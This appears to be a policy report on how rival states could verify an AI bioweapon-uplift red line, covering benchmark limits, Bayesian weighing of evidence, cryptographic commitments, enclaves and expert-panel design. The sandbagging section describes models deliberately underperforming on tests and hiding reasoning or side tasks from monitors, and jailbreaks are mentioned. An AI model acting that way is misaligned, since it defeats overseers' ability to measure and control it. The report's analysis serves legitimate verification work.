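A model can do well on a proxy task and still be of little use to an attacker. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which gave novices a large advantage on written problems but no clear one in the laboratory. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a study of how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. Active Site's tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. But they could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, while a real attacker might have more time and a knowledgeable friend.

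Specialists disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. The trial's low completion rates suggest a good deal. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so security planners should not rely on attackers being inexperienced. The reanalysis partly supports them, since bad advice had caused failures that looked like clumsiness.

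A model may also succeed from memory, because test questions and answers that appear online can enter its training data. Some human participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public test sets online, and the researchers stopped using one of those sets early. OpenAI avoids this problem in one test by asking its model to predict the results of 21 experiments that the scientists have not yet made public. SecureBio built a second version of its virology test to resist shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both versions, so the shortcuts that the second version blocks probably contributed little to its score on the first.

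Restricting access to the questions protects the test from this kind of leak and from attackers. It also prevents the accused laboratory from inspecting them. If State A showed the laboratory the questions, State A could not safely use them to test the next model.

A model might also fail deliberately, or its developer might make it fail, which researchers call sandbagging. State B's laboratory could hand over a weakened version or train its model to give poor answers about viruses. A capable model might recognise a test and hold back without anyone telling it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported that the company's monitoring had found no sandbagging. It also reported that the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, which might make it harder to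 monitor. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model can hide knowledge much more easily than it can fake having it.

Refusals also complicate scoring. On one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero for each refusal, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its virology scores. A model that often refuses would look less capable under the first method, even if someone with a jailbreak could get the same help from it.

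Finally, evaluators usually test a version of the model with some or all safeguards removed, but the public gets a version with the safeguards on. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with added safeguards that block such help. Whether that release would breach a red line against releasing models that give weapons uplift depends on how the agreement treats safeguards and how well they work. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version with some safeguards switched off refused only about 2 percent of one set of dangerous requests, while the versions with full safeguards refused them all. But about 90 percent of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

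State A would therefore need to show both that the model has the ability and that ordinary users can access it. A proxy test on a version without safeguards supports only the first claim.

### How much one test should change a panel's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an opinion. Suppose that before any testing, a panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the laboratory's model is dangerous. A proxy test flags 90 percent of dangerous models, but also 20 percent of safe ones.

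In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The test flags 270 of the dangerous models and 140 of the safe ones, or 410 in all. A flagged model therefore has a 270 in 410 chance of being dangerous, or about 66 percent.

Suppose a second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Of the models the first test flagged, the second flags 243 of the 270 dangerous ones and 28 of the 140 safe ones. A model that both tests flag has a 243 in 271 chance of being dangerous, or about 90 percent.

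The second step depends on the two tests being independent. If they use similar questions, a safe model that does well on one for a misleading reason will probably do well on the other for the same reason. Suppose the second test repeats the first test's result half the time and is independent the other half. It then flags 95 percent of the dangerous models that the first test flagged, but also 60 percent of the safe ones. Of the 410, it flags about 256 dangerous models and 84 safe ones.

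| How the second test relates to the first | Chance that a model flagged by both is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Independent | About 90% |
| Repeats the first result half the time | About 75% |
| Always repeats the first result | About 66% |

Tests of AI models are often not independent of one another. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) both list a test on predicting how altered shells of the same harmless gene-therapy virus will behave. If State A ran that test and the laboratory's own files contained a result from it, the two reports together would give the panel little more evidence than one. Agreement between a written test and a laboratory trial should count for more, because the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

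The panel also needs to know about tests that cleared the model. If the first test flags the model and an independent second test does not, the probability falls to about 19 percent. State A could make its case look far stronger by reporting only the first test, which is one reason to require it to register every test before running it.

State B would probably dispute the starting figure. If the panel began at 5 percent instead of 30, one flag would raise the probability to only about 19 percent, and two independent flags to about 52 percent. State B would have more justification for disputing the error rates. Somebody would have to run the test on many models already known to be safe to establish that it flags 20 percent of them, and nobody has such a collection. If the test actually flagged 50 percent of safe models, a single flag would raise the panel's probability from 30 percent to only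 about 44 percent.

The false alarm rate probably rises as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the experts on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most objective tests. A test that every new model passes no longer helps to separate the dangerous models from the rest. Developers therefore need harder tests, but in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, MCNAIR observed that the newest automated test for Anthropic's higher biological threshold dated from May.

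Better evidence also takes longer to collect. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access to the model, in time for the launch. Active Site's laboratory work took eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the work ended. By then, developers had released newer models.

How sure the panel has to be depends on whether its finding would lead to precautions or sanctions. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. A 66 percent chance that a model is dangerous is ample reason for such safeguards, but a poor basis for sanctions, because about a third of the models with that chance would be safe.

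States A and B could avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the test into the red line. The agreement could forbid the release of any model that scores above a stated level on a named test, unless the laboratory shows that its safeguards block the help in question. State A would then have to prove only the score, not what a novice could do with the model. The two states would first have to agree on that level, and OpenAI has not yet settled on one for a newer test in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory and altered harmless organisms. A fixed test would also give the laboratory a strong reason to train its model to fail, so the evaluators would need fresh questions for each model and a way to confirm that the laboratory released the version they tested.

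## Sealed transcripts, escrow and proofs that reveal nothing else

A laboratory can prove years later that it has not changed its safety test results, even if nobody else saw them at the time. On the day of the test, it publishes a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed results. Inspectors can later check the results against this fingerprint. Related methods can prove a fact about a secret without revealing it.

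### How a commitment works

To seal a transcript, the laboratory computes:

c = H(r, m)

Here m is the transcript and r is a long random number that the laboratory keeps secret. H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The laboratory publishes c. To open the commitment, it hands over r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the result is c.

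A good commitment is "binding", meaning that the laboratory cannot find a different transcript that gives the same c. It is also "hiding", meaning that c reveals nothing about the transcript. Hiding depends on the random number. If State A sealed its intercepted message without one, State B could guess the wording, hash its guess and learn that State A had the message.

A commitment proves only that the transcript existed by the time c became public. If State A kept c in its own files, it could invent a transcript later and backdate it. Someone else, such as a newspaper that prints c, therefore has to record the date. State A also has to disclose how many commitments it has made. Otherwise it could seal one report that the model passed a test and another that the model failed, then open whichever supported its case.

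### Opening 60 transcripts out of 10,000

Suppose the laboratory in State B has 10,000 test transcripts. It computes a fingerprint for each, hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on. After 14 rounds one fingerprint remains, and the laboratory publishes it. To open a single transcript while keeping the rest sealed, the laboratory hands over the transcript, its random number and at most 14 other fingerprints, which are enough to recompute the published one.

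Inspectors then choose 60 transcripts at random. They must choose after the laboratory has published the fingerprint, or the laboratory could falsify only the transcripts they were not going to open. If the laboratory falsified 5 percent of the transcripts, each choice has a 95 percent chance of missing the falsified ones. The chance that all 60 choices miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent.

| Falsified transcripts | Chance that 60 openings miss them all | Openings needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
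|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 4.6% | About 60 |
| 100 (1%) | 55% | About 300 |
| 5 (0.05%) | 97% | About 4,500 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread falsification but likely to miss a few altered transcripts, which may be all the laboratory needs to hide. Inspectors could improve their chances by opening a larger share of the conversations about viruses.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false transcript they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing all 500 rises from 4.6 percent to about 22 percent. The fingerprint doesn't help, because a transcript that was false when the laboratory sealed it will still match. Inspectors would have to compare the transcript with server logs or give the model the same prompts again.

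Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar method for whole data centres. Devices on the network cables would record what the AI chips process. The owner would keep the records, and the inspecting state would receive only their fingerprints. Inspectors would pick records at random, and the owner would load them into computers with no outside connection. Those computers would rerun the work and output only what both sides had agreed to disclose.

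Cankaya expects sampling to deter a state that wants to cheat secretly, because one bad record could expose it. But a hardware fault or software bug can also cause a fingerprint mismatch. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, so that a state can't pass off cheating as an accident and the treaty doesn't collapse over a real fault.

### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

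In April 2026 Anthropic used commitments for software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. More than 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published fingerprints of reports and attack programs in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

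The post's appendix lists 15 fingerprints. All 15 documents were still secret on 17 July, though the deadline had not passed for any flaw reported since early March. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about what the files contain, and that they "could be empty".

Anthropic launched a much larger public ledger in May. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the ledger then showed 1,596 reported flaws. By 2 November it held 7,349 fingerprints, according to Anthropic (2026).

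Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the ledger reveals each flaw in stages. Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, readers see only a fingerprint and a date. After telling them, Anthropic adds severity ratings. When the agreed period of secrecy ends, it normally publishes the sealed file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. The fields listed for the sealed file do not include a random number, but a long technical report is hard to guess word for word.

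Anthropic has opened some of these entries. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) counted 27 opened entries in June and ten others that were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day limit. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 software projects. *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 217 marked fixed in November.

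Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures and found that they did not match. For example, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws when the ledger showed 202. Garrity's two reviews include no account of recomputing a fingerprint, which would have shown whether Anthropic had changed a report after sealing it.

The dates are the ledger's main weakness. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day anyone computed the fingerprint. An outsider should therefore trust only the date of the earliest copy of the ledger that somebody else saved. This could matter in an argument over who found a flaw first. Garrity found that the software's maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

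Anthropic never removes a fingerprint. It had withdrawn 245 entries by September, but readers could still see that they had existed. The same rule would stop State A from quietly dropping a sealed test that cleared the laboratory's model.

### Escrow and split keys

Evidence escrow, unlike a commitment, makes it possible to recover a transcript that its owner has lost or destroyed, because a trusted holder keeps a copy. State A could encrypt its transcripts, deposit them with the holder and divide the key among several parties, so that none of them could read the transcripts alone.

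In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to divide a key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7. State A picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives three key holders one point each: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line through their points to find that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a version of this arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

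The choice of key holders decides who can block a release. Suppose State A, State B and a neutral institute each hold part of the key. If any two parts open the file, the institute can side with either state against the other. If opening it takes all three, State B can prevent the panel from seeing the evidence. With five holders, any three of whom can open the file, a thief would have to rob three of them, and the evidence would survive the loss of two parts. But once the holders combine their parts, a dishonest reader can copy the transcripts, so the holders should open the file on a computer with no outside connection.

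Anthropic's rules for software flaws are one example of release conditions. The company normally allows maintainers 90 days before releasing details, but aims for seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maintainers do not reply within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Garrity found two conflicting passages in the policy, the kind of contradiction two hostile states would exploit. One commits Anthropic to releasing details after 90 days or when a fix appears, whichever comes first, while the other generally has it wait 45 days after a fix.

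A fixed disclosure date suits software because users can install a fix before the details come out. It would not suit instructions for growing a pathogen, which may stay dangerous indefinitely. State A's transcripts should go only to the panel's readers, on a formal request. A committee could vet later applicants, much as IBBIS does for Microsoft's restricted protein data.

Escrow also gives thieves a target. A stolen file may become readable years later if someone breaks the encryption, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Cankaya's design avoids this danger by keeping all confidential records, even encrypted ones, in the owner's building. But the owner could then destroy a record that inspectors asked for, which is another reason to treat an unexplained gap in the records as a breach.

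### A warhead test that reveals nothing about the warhead

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) applied it to a physical object.

If a treaty required a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to know that each one was real, but the state would not want them to learn its design. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", electronics that would measure the warhead and hide the measurements from the inspectors. The inspectors would worry that the state had rigged the electronics, which the state in turn would worry might leak the measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead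 Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the barriers make an inspection system more complex and harder to certify.

Their alternative never records the secret image in the first place. Glaser (2015) sets out the steps:

1. The inspectors have a reference warhead, which they already accept as genuine, and a second warhead to test.
2. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.
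3. The inspectors choose at random which set to use on which warhead.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds its image to the negative.

Suppose every detector behind a genuine warhead should finish at 5,000 counts. The host preloads 3,200 counts on a detector that 1,800 neutrons would reach through the warhead, and 1,000 on a detector that 4,000 would reach. If the test warhead matches, every detector finishes at about 5,000 and the inspectors see a uniform image. If someone has removed material and 2,300 neutrons reach the first detector instead, its total is 5,500, which the inspectors can see.

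A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors with a negative of the fake. But the inspectors have a 50 percent chance of using that set on the genuine warhead, which would expose the cheating. The chance of cheating successfully five times in a row is 1 in 32, about 3 percent, so five rounds give the inspectors more than 95 percent confidence.

Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* suggested that the method could detect diverted material very reliably. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated the method on real objects, confirming that two were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors had no electronics to tamper with. The method cannot establish whether the reference warhead is genuine, so if the reference is a dummy, an identical dummy will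 pass.

### Proofs about software and AI models

A software flaw suits a zero-knowledge proof because a computer can check for it. Whoever finds the flaw can prove that some input makes a program read memory it should not, without revealing the input. Cheesecloth, a system that Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues presented in 2023, produced such proofs for flaws in older versions of real software, including the Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL.

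For an AI test, the laboratory would first publish fingerprints of its model and of the test questions. It could then prove that an agreed marking program scored this model's answers to those questions above 80 percent, without revealing the model, the questions or the answers.

The calculations are slow. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, the laboratory's 10,000 transcripts would take one machine about 104 days, and a random sample of 60 would take 15 hours. Newer methods are probably faster, but leading AI models are much larger than the one tested. Cankaya prefers to rerun sampled work in a closed room, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature.

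The marking program is a bigger obstacle than the cost. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but nobody has one that can read a laboratory protocol and tell whether the virus would grow. If another AI model did the marking, the proof would show only that that model gave a high mark.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. State A could load its secret questions into one, and the laboratory could load its model. The chip would run only code that both sides had approved and release only the score. It would also use a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of which code and model it had run. Neither side would see the other's secrets, so State A could use the same questions again on the next model.

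*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) predicted that basic versions of this would be available soon, but said existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its statements. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to recover such keys from Intel servers by reading the traffic to their memory. The laboratory in State B would have as much time alone with its servers as it liked, unless inspectors guarded them.

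Each state would also have to trust the company that made the chip. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial suppliers to keep out foreign intelligence agencies, or their own. The working paper instead proposes using several simple machines from different supply chains that check one another's results.

### Demonstrating a result

Sometimes the easiest way to prove an ability is to use it. A doubter sets a fresh problem that only someone with a working method could solve, and the claimant returns the answer without explaining the method.

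Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) shows when this works. It reported two attacks that Mythos Preview had found, at a cost of about $100,000 each. One attack, on a proposed quantum-resistant digital signature scheme called HAWK, cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

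The next day the cryptographer Matthew Green explained, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, why the HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a small version of the scheme that its designers had provided as a challenge, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack would take 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it, and specialists have to check the analysis by hand. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that its formal statement means what people think it means.

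Anthropic's experience supports Green's point. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers, who were not cryptographers by training, then spent nearly a month checking it. Anthropic had not finished studying another attack, on a weakened version of a cipher called LEA, but was much more confident in it because researchers could pick a random key and watch the attack recover that key. An outsider could set the same test without learning how the attack worked.

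If the red line concerned hacking, a panel could use this method by building a new computer network, letting State A's testers attack it with the model, and seeing whether the model got in. For biological weapons, a full demonstration would mean making the pathogen. State A could demonstrate a harmless version of the task, but its claim would then concern how much the model improves a novice's chances, which is closer to the AES result. Even Active Site's laboratory trial left it unclear whether AI had helped novices, so one successful novice would prove very little.

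### The right model and the right verdict

None of these methods can show by itself that the laboratory tested the model it sells. The laboratory can publish a fingerprint of the model, and an enclave can confirm that the tested file matches it. But State A's testers, who bought access over the internet, saw only the text they received and could not tell which file had produced it. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in an enclave both during the test and when customers use it, then comparing the two fingerprints. The laboratory would have to rebuild its commercial service around the enclave before any dispute began.

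Even then, a fingerprint may reveal little about how a model behaves. A minor update changes the fingerprint completely but may leave a dangerous ability untouched. The agreement would also need fingerprints of the safeguards the laboratory adds to the model.

The fingerprints can show that Claude's sealed severity ratings have not changed, but not that they are correct. Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed, and found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude has not seen.

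Garrity also recounts that Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. He could judge the findings because he knew the software and could examine the code. A panel with State A's transcripts would likewise need biologists who could judge the instructions, and both states would have to accept those biologists.

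## Choosing expert panels that rival states will trust

From 1976 to 1996, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries worked together on detecting nuclear tests, though for most of that time their governments were far from agreeing on a complete ban. States A and B would need the same kind of cooperation to form a panel they both accepted. Such cooperation has worked best when the experts began before anyone had made an accusation.

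### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden formally proposed the group at disarmament talks in Geneva, according to the meeting record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976). Its members studied how countries could share readings from earthquake sensors, which also pick up underground explosions. They first reviewed research, then designed a monitoring network, and eventually tested the seismic part at full scale. The 1996 test ban treaty includes that network and three others that follow the same model. Governments had given the group long mandates and let it manage itself, and scientific institutions in many countries contributed heavily.

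Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years and directed NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory, for nearly all that time, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. He did not look neutral, since Norway belonged to NATO and the United States had paid for NORSAR's sensors, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. But waves from a large explosion reach stations in many countries, so Soviet scientists did not have to rely on Norwegian readings. After the Cold War, a comparison with American and Soviet test records showed that NORSAR had missed none of the tests.

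An AI panel could get some of the same reassurance if members from each state separately gave the laboratory's model the same prompts.

VERTIC (2019), a London organisation that works on verification, used the group as a precedent when it consulted governments about a similar group for nuclear disarmament. For AI, the precedent suggests that rivals could agree on a test for weapons uplift and how to mark it. It is weaker evidence that they could agree on whether a breach had occurred, because the group never had to decide whether a country had cheated. The treaty leaves that judgement to governments.

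### A measuring machine that three parties built together

The Trilateral Initiative, which Russia proposed in 1996, brought together the United States, Russia and the IAEA. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of weapons, without its inspectors learning how the weapons worked. Their experts settled on checking whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount (Mayhew 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). A machine would measure the contents behind an information barrier and show a green or red light for each check.

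The harder problem was who should supply the machine. If the Agency supplied it, the United States and Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. If they accepted it, the Agency would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The three parties therefore agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together.

Experts from all three describe the design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). The machine had an open mode, which let inspectors see the raw data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode for classified ones. The designers kept the measuring equipment separate from the security controls, so the equipment could not detect which mode was on and should behave the same in both. Inspectors could also feed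 in simulated detector signals, so they did not have to rely entirely on samples from the host country. If anyone broke into the machine in secure mode, it cut its power and lost the classified data.

Two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode, and their builders spent a long time looking for the causes because the barrier hid the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host, over a one-way link that would prevent tampering.

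American and Russian leaders declared the study complete in 2002, before the parties had settled the costs or how to authenticate the equipment. Scientists from the two countries kept working on the machine and tested a prototype as late as 2010, but nobody has used it to verify an agreement.

States A and B could likewise jointly build the secure computers for testing AI models. They would have to do so before a dispute began, because after that each would suspect the other's engineers.

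### The sinking of the *Cheonan*

On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* split apart and sank, killing 46 sailors. South Korea set up the Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group, with 50 Korean members and 24 foreign experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010) blamed a torpedo made in North Korea. Five days before the group announced this finding, a dredging ship had recovered propellers, a motor and a steering section that matched a drawing in a North Korean export brochure.

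A separate intelligence task force from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia examined who had fired the torpedo. It reported that a few small submarines had left a North Korean base two or three days before the attack and returned two or three days after it. It also reported that all submarines from neighbouring countries had been in or near their bases. The task force relied partly on classified analysis.

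Sweden was the least partisan of the countries that supplied foreign experts, since it was the only one not allied with South Korea. It joined the study of the wreck but not the task force that accused North Korea of firing the torpedo. The Nautilus Institute pointed out Sweden's absence from the task force, and also that outsiders did not know how much each country had contributed to the engineering work.

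North Korea denied attacking the Cheonan and offered to send its own investigators, but South Korea refused. According to The Moscow Times, North Korea called the inquiry a biased exercise by South Korea's allies. A commentator in the South China Morning Post complained that nobody had explained why Chinese and Russian experts were not invited. Russia did send torpedo and submarine specialists, but only after South Korea had announced its conclusion. A South Korean newspaper later reported that the Russian specialists thought the explosion was consistent with a mine, while an official in Seoul told The Korea Times (2010) that Russia had not yet reached a clear conclusion. *Final report on Cheonan sinking due this month* (Jung, 2010) reported that neither Russia nor China had backed the finding by early July.

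On 9 July the Security Council agreed on a statement, published in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship ‘Cheonan’* (2010), that condemned the attack but did not name the attacker. It expressed concern "in view of" the inquiry's finding that North Korea was responsible, and took note of North Korea's denial. The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* nevertheless called the Council's statement an endorsement of the inquiry's findings.

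The physical evidence may well have been right, but Russia and China were checking the finished work of a group they had not helped to choose. Inviting their experts in April might not have changed either government's position, since both had political reasons to avoid blaming North Korea, but it would have removed an easy objection. State B would have the same objection if State A's allies supplied all the foreign biologists.

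### American eavesdropping through the UN inspectors in Iraq

Trust can also collapse after a body starts work. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which looked for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991, relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the US government confirmed that it had installed eavesdropping equipment at UNSCOM's request. It gave the commission's leaders the intercepted material about weapons and kept the rest. Some of the information reportedly helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

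In March *The Washington Post* reported a second operation, apparently carried out without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to transmit pictures from the inspectors' cameras. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the newspaper said the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman refused to say whether the US had kept this from UNSCOM, but said everything the US did was meant to support the commission.

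Iraq had already blocked the inspections in 1998, but the reports made UNSCOM harder to defend, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Under the new body's staffing plan (United Nations, 2000), the UN would pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. They could also give the new body intelligence but would receive none in return.

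Those rules dealt with inspectors' divided loyalties better than with rigged equipment, because paying the inspectors from a UN budget would not have revealed a hidden antenna.

### RAND's proposal to leave governments out

In 2017 the American research institute RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium to investigate who was behind major cyberattacks. It would have no government members, because RAND thought that governments had useful intelligence but that their involvement could make the findings less independent. Its experts would come from universities, technology companies and policy institutes (Internet Governance Project, 2017). The consortium would choose its cases by an open procedure and publish its conclusions for public review.

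Private experts can have government ties too. RAND noted that the Russian company Kaspersky Lab had been accused of overlooking suspected Russian attacks, and that the CIA's investment fund had helped finance the American company FireEye. RAND hoped that panel members from many countries would balance one another.

The proposal would be harder to apply to AI. The technology companies with the most relevant staff include the developers a panel might investigate, and their competitors. Public review would also be impossible for the parts of State A's transcripts that contain dangerous instructions. But governments could copy the idea of a standing body, so they would not have to assemble a panel in the middle of a dispute.

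### Members, vetoes and vetting

Research on AI treaties has mostly been about detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and leaves for future work how an international institution should make its decisions.

A panel that combines neutral experts with members named by each state avoids two problems, provided that the states can find neutral members. If all the experts were neutral, nobody would have a strong reason to look for mistakes on State B's behalf. A panel named entirely by the two states would probably split evenly.

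The two states could agree in peacetime on a list of 15 neutral candidates. After an accusation, each state could strike up to four, which would leave at least seven, and three of those, chosen by lot, would form the panel. The limit on strikes matters because an unlimited veto would let State B reject names for months.

Security clearances are harder, because State A will not trust State B's vetting and a neutral expert might satisfy neither government. The panel could reduce the need for trust by limiting what each person sees. One biologist from each group might read the full transcripts, without taking notes, and give the other six written answers to agreed questions. Including State B's biologist would add little risk, since the laboratory already has the model.

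This arrangement would not work for State A's intercepted message. State A would not show it to State B's members, and if only the neutral members saw it, some of the panel would be voting on evidence they had never read. State A would do better to use the message only as a lead.

The panel could meet in a third country, except when it needed to examine the model at the laboratory. To guard against tampering, it could buy more computers than it needed, let each state pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest. This would probably expose tampering with the whole batch.

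Panel members who disagree should have the right to publish their reasons. The OPCW's experience over Douma suggests that dissent does more damage if it is hidden and then leaks than if it is published openly. The biologists from both sides could check a dissent for dangerous details, so that the majority could not use redactions to weaken it.

Few people both know how to test advanced AI models and have no ties to a company that makes them. Many evaluators have worked for one of these companies, and others depend on them for access to models. But not all nine panel members need to be AI specialists. A virologist can judge whether the instructions would work, a statistician can assess an uplift trial, and a forensic examiner can compare transcripts with server logs. Those fields have far more candidates without ties to an AI company, although some virologists will have worked for a government's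 weapons laboratory. People with ties to AI companies could give evidence and answer questions without voting.

### How much access the panel would need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels are meant to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and were not designed for investigating a breach.

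| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions of versions with and without safeguards, and read the model's reasoning | The model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also a detailed description of how the company tested it | At least 20 working days |
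| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Even AL1 would improve on some current practice. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

State A's testers, who bought ordinary access, had less access than AL1 provides. The panel could use AL1 to repeat their conversations and see whether the safeguards blocked dangerous help. If it suspected the laboratory had trained the model to hide an ability, it could use the retraining allowed at AL2 to try to bring that ability out. State B could fairly object if the retraining data itself taught the model something dangerous, because the public never had that version. Inspecting the model's internal workings might settle some of these arguments, but Charnock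 and colleagues say outside evaluators have not yet tried this on a closed commercial model.

The panel needs AL3 information more than it needs the deepest access to the model. To judge the accusation that managers ignored a failed test, it needs the laboratory's full internal reports, and AL1 would provide only the company's brief statements about them. Charnock and colleagues allow the level to vary by kind of access, so the panel could start with AL2 for the model and AL3 for the test records. It would also need server logs and proof that the model it examined was the one on sale, neither of which the levels include.

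### Nine members and two voting rules

Suppose State A names three members of the panel, State B names three, and the other three are neutral. Under a simple majority, any five votes are enough for a breach finding. The alternative is to require five votes with at least one from each group.

| Votes for a breach | Simple majority | Majority with a vote from every group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from A's group, 2 neutral, none from B's | Breach | No finding |
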